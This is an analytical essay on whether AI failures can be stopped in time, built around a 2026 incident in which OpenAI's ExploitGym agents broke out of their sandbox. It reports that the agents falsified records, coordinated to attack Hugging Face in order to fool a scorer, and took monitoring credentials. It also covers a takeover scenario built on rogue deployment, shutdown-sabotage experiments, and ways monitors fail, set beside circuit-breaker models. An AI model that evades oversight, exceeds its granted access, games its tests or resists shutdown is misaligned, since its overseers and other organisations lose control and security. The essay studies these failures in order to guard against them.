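In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people and institutions kept control of them. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change things in the world. A very capable system has little power if it cannot spend money or access important machines. Organisations would normally trust a system with something important only after it had proved reliable on less important work, so they should notice early if it pursues its goals recklessly.

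Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this will always work. They favour resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it whatever form the failure takes. Much of this preparation is ordinary engineering, such as giving each program only the access it needs, watching for unusual activity and making systems fail safely. They want defenders everywhere to have good AI tools and oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

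If this view is right, an agent that has beaten a company's defences is still a long way from causing a catastrophe, because the company can rebuild its servers and issue new passwords. Harm on a national scale would occur only if many organisations failed to recover at the same time, or if one that all the others depend on failed to recover.

The argument's weakest assumption is that organisations decide how much power a system has. An agent that finds a flaw in their software can gain access that nobody gave it.

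### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, but never meant to release.

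OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents got around these limits by exploiting flaws in a shared internal service, and some also learned to falsify small parts of the records of their actions.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and spent six days at OpenAI. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

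Most of the agents that started looking for help were stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, there were 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Some of these exercises were probably impossible.

The agents soon found a way to work out the hidden text for any exercise without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer so that they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting its answer on the first day.

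### The attempts to stop them

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The times in the table are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What people did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet | The people who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Responders traced a network alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it | Agents kept administrator access to the shared service for another week |
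| 5–6 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident, removed credentials and rebuilt the service | Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July and were exchanging messages by 16:01 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out | The intrusion ended, but agents carried on inside OpenAI's network |
| 19–20 July | An alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping runs at 17:37 | By the next day, nobody could start a new ExploitGym run |
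| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down everything that used the same family of models | Staff found and stopped one last version on 29 July |

The agents' heavy use of the shared service made it crash on 4 July, and the investigation of the crash revealed that they had taken it over. OpenAI's team closed the route the agents had used and brought a clean copy of the service online at 01:16 on 6 July. (OpenAI's shorter summary dates the rebuild to 8 July, but the detailed log and Wijk and colleagues both give 6 July.) The rebuild also erased the message board, although the people in charge did not know how important the board was.

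The repair kept the agents off the internet for just under 47 hours, and OpenAI had paused its cybersecurity tests for part of that time. The agents then found other flaws and another way to leave messages. This is what the argument about bans would lead us to expect, since the repair didn't change why the agents sought help. It also didn't remove what they had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, so that model's agents had been rewarded in a setting where such boards existed.

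The attack on Hugging Face moved quickly. An agent found 14 working user credentials on the public internet on 10 July, and by 04:38 the next morning agents had obtained confidential information from one of the company's servers. They ran their first command there at 16:07 and within 13 hours had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

This was a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the timing had slowed its response. The company later recovered records of about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its technical timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The last was at 14:14 on 13 July and the first four and a half days earlier, so the agents averaged nearly three recorded actions a minute.

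OpenAI read about the intrusion when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether any of its data was affected. It did not know that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service.

### What people lost and what they got back

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform, along with a limited amount of private data.

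Most of this was repairable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the stolen credentials, which made the stolen copies useless. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it checked that its published software was clean. These findings matter most for the scale of the harm, because many other organisations download and run what Hugging Face hosts. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a product.

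The exposure of private data is harder to reverse. Agents copied some of it to public pages on Hugging Face, where other agents could fetch it. One encrypted a private archive of test material before posting it, which offers some protection. Another posted a few rows of a private dataset. Hugging Face can delete such pages, but neither it nor OpenAI can make a stranger delete a copy. Much of the material came from tests of AI systems, which lose their value if the answers end up in the training data for new models. OpenAI can also delete the copies of the source code on its own machines, but no one can undo the agents' access to it.

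When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still working out whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data. OpenAI said its own customer data and products were unaffected.

OpenAI also had to repair its own systems. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI rebuilt the cluster, locked away the research model and paused some of its training. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI has not published a total cost, but neither company's account suggests harm on a national scale.

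### Why activity fell before the lockout

Much of the attack's activity had died down a day and a half before Hugging Face's lockout, even though the lockout looks like the intervention that ended it. Wijk and colleagues found that a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, at around 01:30 on 12 July. The eleven agents they identified as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning.

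Nobody has publicly explained why the runs ended at the same time. So many agents are unlikely to have used up their budgets at once, and Wijk and colleagues saw no messages in which agents expected it. They think some outside process probably ended the runs. If so, the shutdown was not a response to the attack, which OpenAI did not discover until a week later.

The lockout still mattered. After the coordinators disappeared, the remaining agents collected more credentials from servers in four regions and, early on 13 July, downloaded the source code. The attack had become partly agent-agnostic, since it outlasted its organisers. But when Hugging Face cut the agents off, those whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues describe did little in response. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the board that its credential no longer worked.

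These findings are somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They examined only the period up to 13 July in depth, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

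### The case that people stopped them at a bounded cost

OpenAI did not use its strongest intervention, stopping the runs, until 19 July. On 27 June, responders could have stopped the run but chose not to. The repair on 5 and 6 July blocked particular routes, and agents found others. Stopping runs removed something that every route required, and OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the agents to prevent it. So blocking particular routes failed in this incident, while stopping runs worked, as far as the account shows.

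What happened on 12 July also supports this view. Whatever ended those runs was probably not meant to stop the attack, and the agents had no way to restart themselves. They had administrator access to another company's servers, but they were still running on OpenAI's.

Hugging Face's response is even better evidence for resilience. The company did not know who was attacking it or which model they were using, and it could not switch the agents off. It still detected them, shut them out about two and a half days after they first obtained confidential information, and rebuilt its servers. AI tools helped it notice the intrusion and analyse the logs in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could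 run on its own machines. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for giving many defenders access to capable AI.

Simple precautions might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results come from the company whose safeguards failed, and by then it knew what to look for, so the same precautions might work less well against a new kind of failure. Still, the results suggest that the agents were far from unstoppable.

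### The case that luck and narrow aims limited the harm

Almost every fact in the case above can also be read less reassuringly. OpenAI found the agents in early July because they crashed a service. The coordinators of the attack disappeared for reasons unrelated to anyone's vigilance. OpenAI could switch off the agents on 19 July because they had made little effort to hide from people.

That last point is probably the most important. The agents tried to hide what they were doing from the scorer, but their recorded reasoning was open about it, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Yet the secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, which would have been obviously useful to an agent that wanted to keep running.

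The agents' aims were also broader than "pass the test" suggests. Many began working for the group, sometimes to their own detriment. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs to give the others information, and agents acting as recruiters pressed those with little budget left to take part. One agent recognised that it should not attack an outside company and paused. Another agent then posted permission to proceed with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though the permission had settled the matter. Some agents refused to join, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

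An agent's work can continue after it is stopped if it has left good notes, so budgets limited each agent but not the group. The agent that started the main board met a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget, and gave it a file of notes so that it could take over. The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. Similarly, on 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

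There were plenty of traces, but OpenAI was slow to act on them. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, and OpenAI began stopping runs 68 days later. Even on that last day, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time the agents read the secrets and took over more machines.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal assessment the week they published their findings that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. Those earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file. She was comparing the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, so the figure is not a probability, and the remaining steps could be much harder.

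In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents inside an AI company first set up a rogue deployment, copies of a model that run on the company's computers without its knowledge. They weaken the systems that might detect them and recruit newer models as the company trains them. Meanwhile, the company delegates more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls how the company develops future systems. By then, governments and armed forces may also depend on those systems. Cotra thought agents could probably manage the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

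The view that weak goal-seekers can be stopped relies on their dependence on the operator's computers. That dependence protects people only if the operator knows what is running on those computers. In Cotra's scenario, the agents stay on the company's computers, and the company keeps paying to run them.

Her later steps are much more speculative. Hiding from staff for months is a different task from breaking into a server over a weekend, and the agents in July did not attempt it. The longer a hidden group operates, the more chances people have to find it, and a company that has just been through such an incident will be looking. But the agents did coordinate in large numbers, pass work to successors and obtain a monitoring tool's credentials, and a rogue deployment would need all of these abilities.

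In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei described the danger outside the company if a more capable swarm misbehaved in similar ways. In 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent ...", a network of hacked computers under common control. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

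That would be a catastrophe by most standards, even if everything eventually came back online. Security experts have questioned whether it is realistic, because the internet consists of many different systems and a botnet run by AI would need a lot of resources. Large models don't run well on hacked laptops. But a swarm could do great harm without taking down the entire internet, because many services depend on a few providers such as AWS.

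Neither forecast's date has arrived yet. In November, after disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. The organisations traced the problems to a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and a router installation.

Amodei's scenario depends on whether agents can keep running once their operator wants them to stop. The agents in July held credentials for another company's cloud accounts, which might have given them computing power elsewhere, but they would also have needed a model to run on it. Obtaining a suitable model is getting easier. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and an agent could download an open-weight model just as anyone can.

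### Whether "weak" is a fair word

The agents of July 2026 count as weak goal-seekers because they depended on OpenAI's computers to run and stopped when something there halted them.

Calling their abilities weak would be misleading. They found flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about, and in less than a day they went from running a first command on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They were also clumsy. They overwrote each other's work, ignored each other's requests to pause, and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. But a group of 1,200 agents that run continuously can still be dangerous even if it wastes most of its effort.

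The agents had narrow final goals but were willing to take a fairly broad range of actions to achieve them. At 17:34 on 19 July, an agent with administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters solved one of the exercises it had been given. Staff began stopping the runs three minutes later. Most people would not call an agent weak if it could take over a company's computers, even if it used them to finish an exercise and was not trying to conquer anything.

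"Dependent" would be a more accurate word than "weak" for these goal-seekers. "Weak" sounds like a property of the agent, which only a more capable model would lack. But dependence is a relation between the agent and its operator, so the operator's carelessness can end it without any change in the agent. OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July and was still finding a version of the model in use ten days later, although there is no sign that anything had been hiding it.

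## Whether automatic stops can keep pace

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff took more than five hours to act on an alert about their agents. A program with the right permissions could have cut the agents off in seconds. The view that speed is what makes a failure catastrophic is much weaker if automatic devices can keep up with the failure. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash suggests that some can. But a fast device can still miss a failure or make it worse.

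### When a chain of reactions dies out

Suppose each action in a cascade triggers n further actions on average. The actions might be sales that prompt other programs to sell, or messages that prompt other agents to reply. If n is 0.8, the first action leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, including the first. If n is 0.95, the average total is 20. If n is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until something brings n down.

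*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a version of this threshold for groups of AI agents. (Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the views are their own.) In their model, harm at one agent makes harm at others more likely, as when a trick that works on one agent spreads through a shared tool. If new harms arise independently at a steady rate, the total rate of harm is that rate divided by 1 − n, so it climbs steeply as n approaches 1.

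A breaker ends a cascade by lowering n below 1. If it blocks a fraction b of the triggered actions, n falls to n(1 − b), so the breaker must block more than 1 − 1/n of them, which is about 17% if n is 1.2 and 67% if n is 3. A mild cascade may therefore need only a rate limit. A full pause brings n to zero, but the cascade can resume afterwards if the reasons for reacting remain. For instance, a pause would not have cleared AWS's queue of expired leases, because every lease would still have needed renewing.

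Operators can also lower n before anything goes wrong by splitting the agents into groups that cannot affect each other. In the simplest case that Nagaraj and Lee consider, every agent affects all the others equally. Splitting them into m groups then divides n by m, so two groups lower n from 1.5 to 0.75. If 90% of each agent's influence already falls within its own group, the same split lowers n only to 1.35, and the cascade still grows.

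Running a breaker by watching n directly would be hard. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers, and they expect n to be especially difficult to estimate when it is close to 1, which is when an operator most needs to know it. Their model also leaves out anything that calms a cascade, such as the buyers that falling prices eventually attract. In the model, an event can only make further events more likely.

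A cascade grows once it passes the threshold, but how fast it grows depends on how long each round of reactions takes. With n at 1.2, it takes about 38 rounds to reach one a thousand times as large as the first. That is about four seconds if a round lasts a tenth of a second, and more than a month if it lasts a day.

### How soon a breaker can be sure

A breaker that trips at the first odd reading will trip constantly. To avoid this, it has to collect several readings, which takes time even for a machine. Nagaraj and Lee's condition for a successful stop is that the response time is shorter than the time the failure takes to reach the safety limit.

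In one example, a trading agent starts to build up too much debt and will reach its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor takes a reading every tenth of a second. Because the readings are noisy, it needs about 35 of them, or 3.5 seconds, to detect the problem at a false-alarm level of one in a thousand. Cutting the agent off takes another twentieth of a second, which leaves about 16 seconds to spare. If the monitor takes a reading only every 30 seconds, the same 35 readings take about 17 and a half minutes. On these figures, the monitor has to take a reading at least every 0.57 seconds to stop the agent in time.

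Reducing the false-alarm level to one in a million roughly doubles the detection time. A designer who wants to avoid needless shutdowns will therefore build a slower breaker, however fast the hardware is.

### What a breaker cannot see

Nagaraj and Lee prove that no number of monitors can detect a change that leaves all their readings the same. Suppose that several monitors count a coding agent's destructive operations, but none records what the operations affect. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the company's live code at the same rate, the counts stay the same and no monitor detects the change.

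Monitors can also share a source of error. For example, one forged log would mislead every monitor that relies on it. If half of the variance in each monitor's error is common to all of them, averaging five monitors reduces the variance by 40%, and adding more cannot reduce it by more than half. The remedy is to give the monitors different sources of information, including records of what the agents attempted as well as what they achieved. When a control holds an agent back, the results look normal, so a monitor that checks only results may miss that the agent is still trying.

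The same limits apply to a breaker on one platform. A cascade across ten platforms might increase activity only slightly on each. Even if one operator noticed, its legal protection for triggering a halt for everyone would be unclear, as Reid and colleagues point out.

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that no monitoring of a running system can lower the probability of an act that is both instantaneous and irreversible, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall. Most of this follows from their assumption that interventions cannot affect how often such acts occur. They defend the assumption by arguing that a monitor detects the act only after it has happened. That is convincing for an act with no warning signs. But an agent that behaves strangely all morning may be more likely to send a disastrous payment in the afternoon, and halting it at noon would prevent that.

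The claim is more useful as design advice. If a payment takes an hour to become final, a breaker has an hour to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions is one such delay.

### China's four days with market breakers

In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker tied to the CSI 300, an index of large companies. A 5% move in the index would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

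The breaker tripped on its first trading day, 4 January. After the 15-minute pause, the index went from 5% down to 7% down within a few minutes, and the market closed. On 7 January the index fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in roughly two minutes. The trading day lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

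The usual explanation is a "magnet effect". A trader who sees the index down 4% and expects the market to close at 7% has a reason to sell immediately, because they may otherwise be unable to sell until the next day. Those sales push the index closer to the limit, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to sell. In terms of the threshold, the breaker raised n as the index approached the limit, although it would have brought n to zero once it tripped.

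Traders had other reasons to sell. The yuan was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Share prices fell by more than 5% again on 11 January, after the breaker had been removed. The breaker therefore did not create the pressure to sell, though it probably compressed the selling into a few minutes.

Its design made this worse because the two limits were so close together that the first pause warned traders to sell before the second. US exchanges pause trading when the market falls 7% and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020 the market hit the first limit on four days but never reached the second. This suggests that publishing a limit need not cause a rush to sell before it is reached, although the comparison is imperfect because the markets and crises were different.

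The Chinese case makes it hard to separate runaway loops from goal-seekers. As in a bank run, the traders had goals, but the crash as a whole was not directed at any goal. The traders also knew about the breaker and planned around it, so it affected the loop before it triggered. Simple programs, such as AWS's Enactors, could not have planned around a breaker, but AI agents could, because they can read the rules of a market as easily as traders can.

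Halting a market still differs in some ways from stopping AI agents. Once the market closed, trading stopped, and nothing in the loop tried to reopen it. The agents of July 2026, by contrast, regained internet access after OpenAI's repair. A regulator can also remove a magnet effect by changing the rule that causes it, as China's regulator did.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, had an expert panel investigate. The panel's final report (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting causes, including weak voltage control and the rapid disconnection of power plants.

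Around midday, operators had dealt with two periods of unstable swings in the grid. Their measures calmed the swings but also tended to raise the voltage. The collapse then went as follows, in local time:

1. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, which cut off about 355 megawatts of generation.
2. From 12:33:16, solar and wind plants in several provinces disconnected as well. Within about two seconds, the total loss had passed 2,000 megawatts.
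3. Many of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down. Each loss let it rise further, and the higher voltage triggered the protective devices at other plants.
4. With so much generation gone, the grid's frequency fell. Automatic systems began disconnecting customers to restore the balance, but this also removed load that had been keeping the voltage down.
5. At 12:33:21, protective devices cut the alternating-current lines to France. By 12:33:24 the Iberian grid had collapsed.

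The cascade took 27 seconds from the Granada disconnection. Control-room staff could hardly have diagnosed it in that time, which supports the view that speed matters. The automatic devices were fast enough, but each protected its own equipment by disconnecting it, and together these disconnections removed what the grid needed to stay up. Meanwhile, operators in Spain manually switched some of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage.

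A grid needs power flowing through it all the time, so operators can't pause the whole grid while they decide what to do. Disconnecting one plant protects it but leaves the others to make up the lost power. Similarly, a rule that halts any AI agent showing signs of trouble could overload the agents that take over its work. If they then show signs of trouble too, n for the halts may be above 1.

The automatic disconnections made a blackout more likely, but they also made it easier to contain and reverse. They cut Iberia off from France before the failure could spread much further, and they protected generators and transformers. A line from France was live again by 12:44. Portugal's transmission grid was back shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m., less than 16 hours after the collapse. Large transformers can take a year or more to replace, so a grid that had stayed connected and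 burnt out its equipment might have been down for far longer.

The blackout was a national emergency, and news reports linked several deaths to it, but it ended long before shops ran out of food. It is the best evidence so far that a fast cascade in physical infrastructure does not have to become a lasting catastrophe, at least while the equipment for restarting the grid still works.

Other industries have long had to plan for stops that cause harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of a chemical plant, where suddenly cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Operators therefore have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. AI agents need a similar procedure, since tasks like Ash's background scripts can keep running after a halt.

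### Tiered breakers and compulsory delays for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for a market in which large numbers of AI agents trade services. Monitors would watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents producing new tools unusually fast. The breakers would first act only on the agents involved, for example by raising their fees or rate-limiting them. As a last resort, they would pause all non-essential activity until somebody had identified and contained the problem.

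Tiers make false alarms less harmful, since limiting the rate of a few agents disrupts much less than closing the market. They can also stop a cascade without a full closure, because a small reduction in n can be enough. But the market would have to pay for monitoring and keep people available to investigate each halt, and it would lose some useful work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm human checkers with the volume of its output. They also expect agents with thorough safety checks to be slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut them unless the market rewards safety.

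These breakers would miss several kinds of failure:

- A single irreversible act need not raise any of the measured quantities before it happens.
- Slow harm can stay below every limit for months.
- A failure may run through activity that the market counts as essential, which even the highest tier would leave running.
- Agents may move their dealings somewhere the monitors do not cover.

Reid and colleagues propose a different measure, a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action in the market. Their example is shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents move to the next one, and the cycle repeats. A delay would slow the cycle and give suppliers and regulators time to respond.

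A delay alone does not change n. If n is 1.2 and each round takes a tenth of a second, adding a compulsory ten-second wait to each round increases the time for thousandfold growth from about four seconds to about six and a half minutes. That might be long enough for a person to notice, but the cascade would still be growing. Delays and breakers therefore work best together, since the delay gives a breaker time to confirm the cascade before it trips.

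With a ten-second delay before each purchase, an agent that has to make 200 purchases one after another would spend over half an hour waiting. Delays can also do harm when acting fast is helpful, such as when blocking a fraudulent payment or balancing a power grid. And shopping agents that commit to a price ten seconds before they buy may find that it has changed, so they could keep overshooting at a slower pace, much like officials who correct a price using old information.

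For deals between organisations, Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period, during which people can cancel a transaction before it becomes final. In their example, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, which the company could then cancel during the clearance period. A clearance period addresses irreversibility more than speed, and it fails if nobody looks at the deal before the period ends.

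Both groups want to hide details of the monitoring so that agents cannot plan around it. This would weaken the magnet effect, at least at first, but would also make it harder for honest users to plan. Agents that keep tripping a breaker can learn roughly where its limit is, so a hidden limit probably works best if operators change it from time to time.

These devices are little use against an agent that can tamper with them. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Certain models did so in up to 97% of runs. The tests were artificial, and in a set of more realistic scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour. Safety devices can still be targets. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious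 software that attackers had written to reprogram its safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

Perez proposes putting the stop where the agent cannot reach it. A model can only produce a request to send an email, which an ordinary program must then carry out. Whoever controls that program can cancel its password or cut its connection, whatever the model produces. An automatic stop there would be fast and hard for the agent to prevent by argument, provided that the agent has not obtained another password.

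### When nobody uses the stop

Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop needs a working device, someone with the authority to use it, and agreement about what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. Perez tests this on six scenarios in which a stop fails, three of which do not fall under speed, irreversibility or adaptivity.

| Scenario | Why the stop fails | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
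| An agent sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations | The sales are complete before anyone reacts, and unwinding them is slow and costly | Speed, then irreversibility |
| An agent lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is at home | The child has no account and there is no button to press | None: access |
| An agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's water | The agent stops, but the plants take days to recover and people have no other supply | Irreversibility |
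| A system gets round a safeguard on dangerous knowledge and uses it to cause mass harm | The system may resist, and proof of the danger may be scarce | Adaptivity, then irreversibility |
| An assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step justifies a stop | None: recognition |
| A pilot continues an unstable approach to a runway | The pilot could abort the landing and is supposed to, but does not | None: decision |

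It is clearer to treat the use of a stop as a separate condition than to count the last two as failures of speed because the response time is very long. Otherwise, even the slowest failure would count as fast as long as everyone ignored it. OpenAI's on-call staff faced something like the pilot's choice on 27 June 2026, when they could have stopped a run but advised that there was no need.

AI failures often seem to go unstopped. Perez had two language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent, incidents involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while those involving informational or economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority. The database probably overstates the problem, because failures that are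 stopped early are less likely to make the news.

Automation can help with recognition and decision. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of agents' violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. A breaker also avoids the delay that comes when a pilot hesitates. But somebody still has to decide what it may cut off, and a blunt rule can cut off far too much. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the public one did not return worldwide until 1 July.

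Getting people to use existing stops can cost little. In February 2026, a man's clothing got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, trapping him. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

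## A worked model in which each factor can decide

The two escalator accidents differed in how soon somebody pressed the stop button. In other failures people acted promptly, but the stop did not hold, or it held and the damage remained. Speed, adaptivity and irreversibility could work together, so that the importance of each depends on the other two. Counting the cases that support each factor separately would then miss this dependence.

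A small model shows how. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### Setting up the model

Suppose the damage from a failure doubles in each period of length d. The point of no return is ten doublings away, at 1,024 times the initial damage, so an unstopped failure reaches it at time 10d. The first intervention takes effect at time T, and others follow at intervals of r. Each intervention has an independent probability q of not working, and the first one that works ends the failure permanently.

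If T is earlier than 10d, the number of attempts that fit in is

n = 1 + (10d − T)/r, with the fraction rounded down.

If T is later, n is 0. Catastrophe follows only if every attempt fails:

P(catastrophe) = qⁿ, which is 1 when n = 0.

Speed enters the model as d compared with T and r, and irreversibility as the ten doublings. Adaptivity enters as q, because interventions fail more often against a process that finds other routes. Operator mistakes, such as cutting off the wrong machine, also raise q. If competition drives the process, q is close to 1 for any measure that affects only one firm.

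T is the response time, including detection. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, also counts the time needed to validate an alert, interpret it, escalate it, approve an action, carry it out and confirm that it worked.

"Catastrophe" in the model means passing the point of no return, so irreversibility is necessary for it by definition.

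### Four cases

| Case | Damage doubles every | Attempts take effect | Attempts in time | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fast cascade, human response | minute | after an hour | 0 | 100%, even at q = 0 |
| 1. Fast cascade, automatic stop | minute | after five seconds | at least 1 | 0% at q = 0 |
| 2. Slow failure | day | on day 2.5, then daily | 8 | 0.4% at q = 0.5, 66% at q = 0.95 |
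| 3. Quicker failure | 7 hours | on day 2.5, then daily | 1 | 50% at q = 0.5 |
| 4. No point of no return | any period | at any interval | unlimited | 0% for any q below 1 |

In the first case, speed decides the outcome. The failure passes the point of no return after ten minutes, and the people who could have stopped it arrive 50 minutes after that. Their intervention would have worked perfectly if they had arrived in time. An equally reliable automatic device that acts after five seconds stops the cascade when the damage has grown by only 6%.

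In the second case, responders get eight attempts, and adaptivity decides the outcome. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 makes catastrophe about 170 times as likely, even though the damage grows no faster and the responders are no slower. Faster responses would not help much at q = 0.95. Trying every 12 hours instead of every day would give responders 16 attempts, but the risk of catastrophe would still be 44%. They would need 90 attempts to bring it below 1%, compared with seven at q = 0.5.

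The third case keeps q at 0.5 and the same responders but shortens the doubling time from a day to seven hours. The point of no return now comes after 70 hours. The first attempt takes effect at 60 hours and the second would take effect at 84, so only the first comes in time, and the risk rises from 0.4% to 50%. If the damage doubled every five hours, even the first attempt would be too late.

In the fourth case, some attempt eventually succeeds, so the failure is never a catastrophe, though the damage before then could be absurdly large. At q = 0.95, success takes 20 attempts on average. On the second case's schedule, that is about three weeks, and damage that doubles daily grows about three million times in that period. The case is realistic for an agent that keeps renaming files when there is a good backup. In most other situations, the damage either stops growing or becomes impossible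 to repair.

### Multiplying and compounding

Some published models of catastrophe multiply their factors. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. They write the probability of extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past the response, and e the chance that it then kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. Halving any one of the three halves p. They therefore advise asking which factor people can halve most often for a given budget. This is rarely one that is close to 100%. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for instance, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and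 on securing food afterwards.

The doubling model is roughly a closer look at their middle layer. The factors compound there because speed and the point of no return set the exponent n, the number of attempts, while adaptivity sets the base q. Halving q divides the risk by 256 when there are eight attempts, but changes nothing when there are none, as in the asteroid problem. The factors therefore generally work together, but in a particular case one can make the others irrelevant.

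In this model, building up enough reserves to double the damage a country can withstand delays the point of no return by only one doubling time. That gives responders another day if the failure doubles daily, which halves the risk at q = 0.5, but only another minute if it doubles every minute. Reserves help much more when they make the harm repairable at almost any size, as Railway's off-site copies did for PocketOS's data.

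### SARS, influenza and the spread that nobody sees

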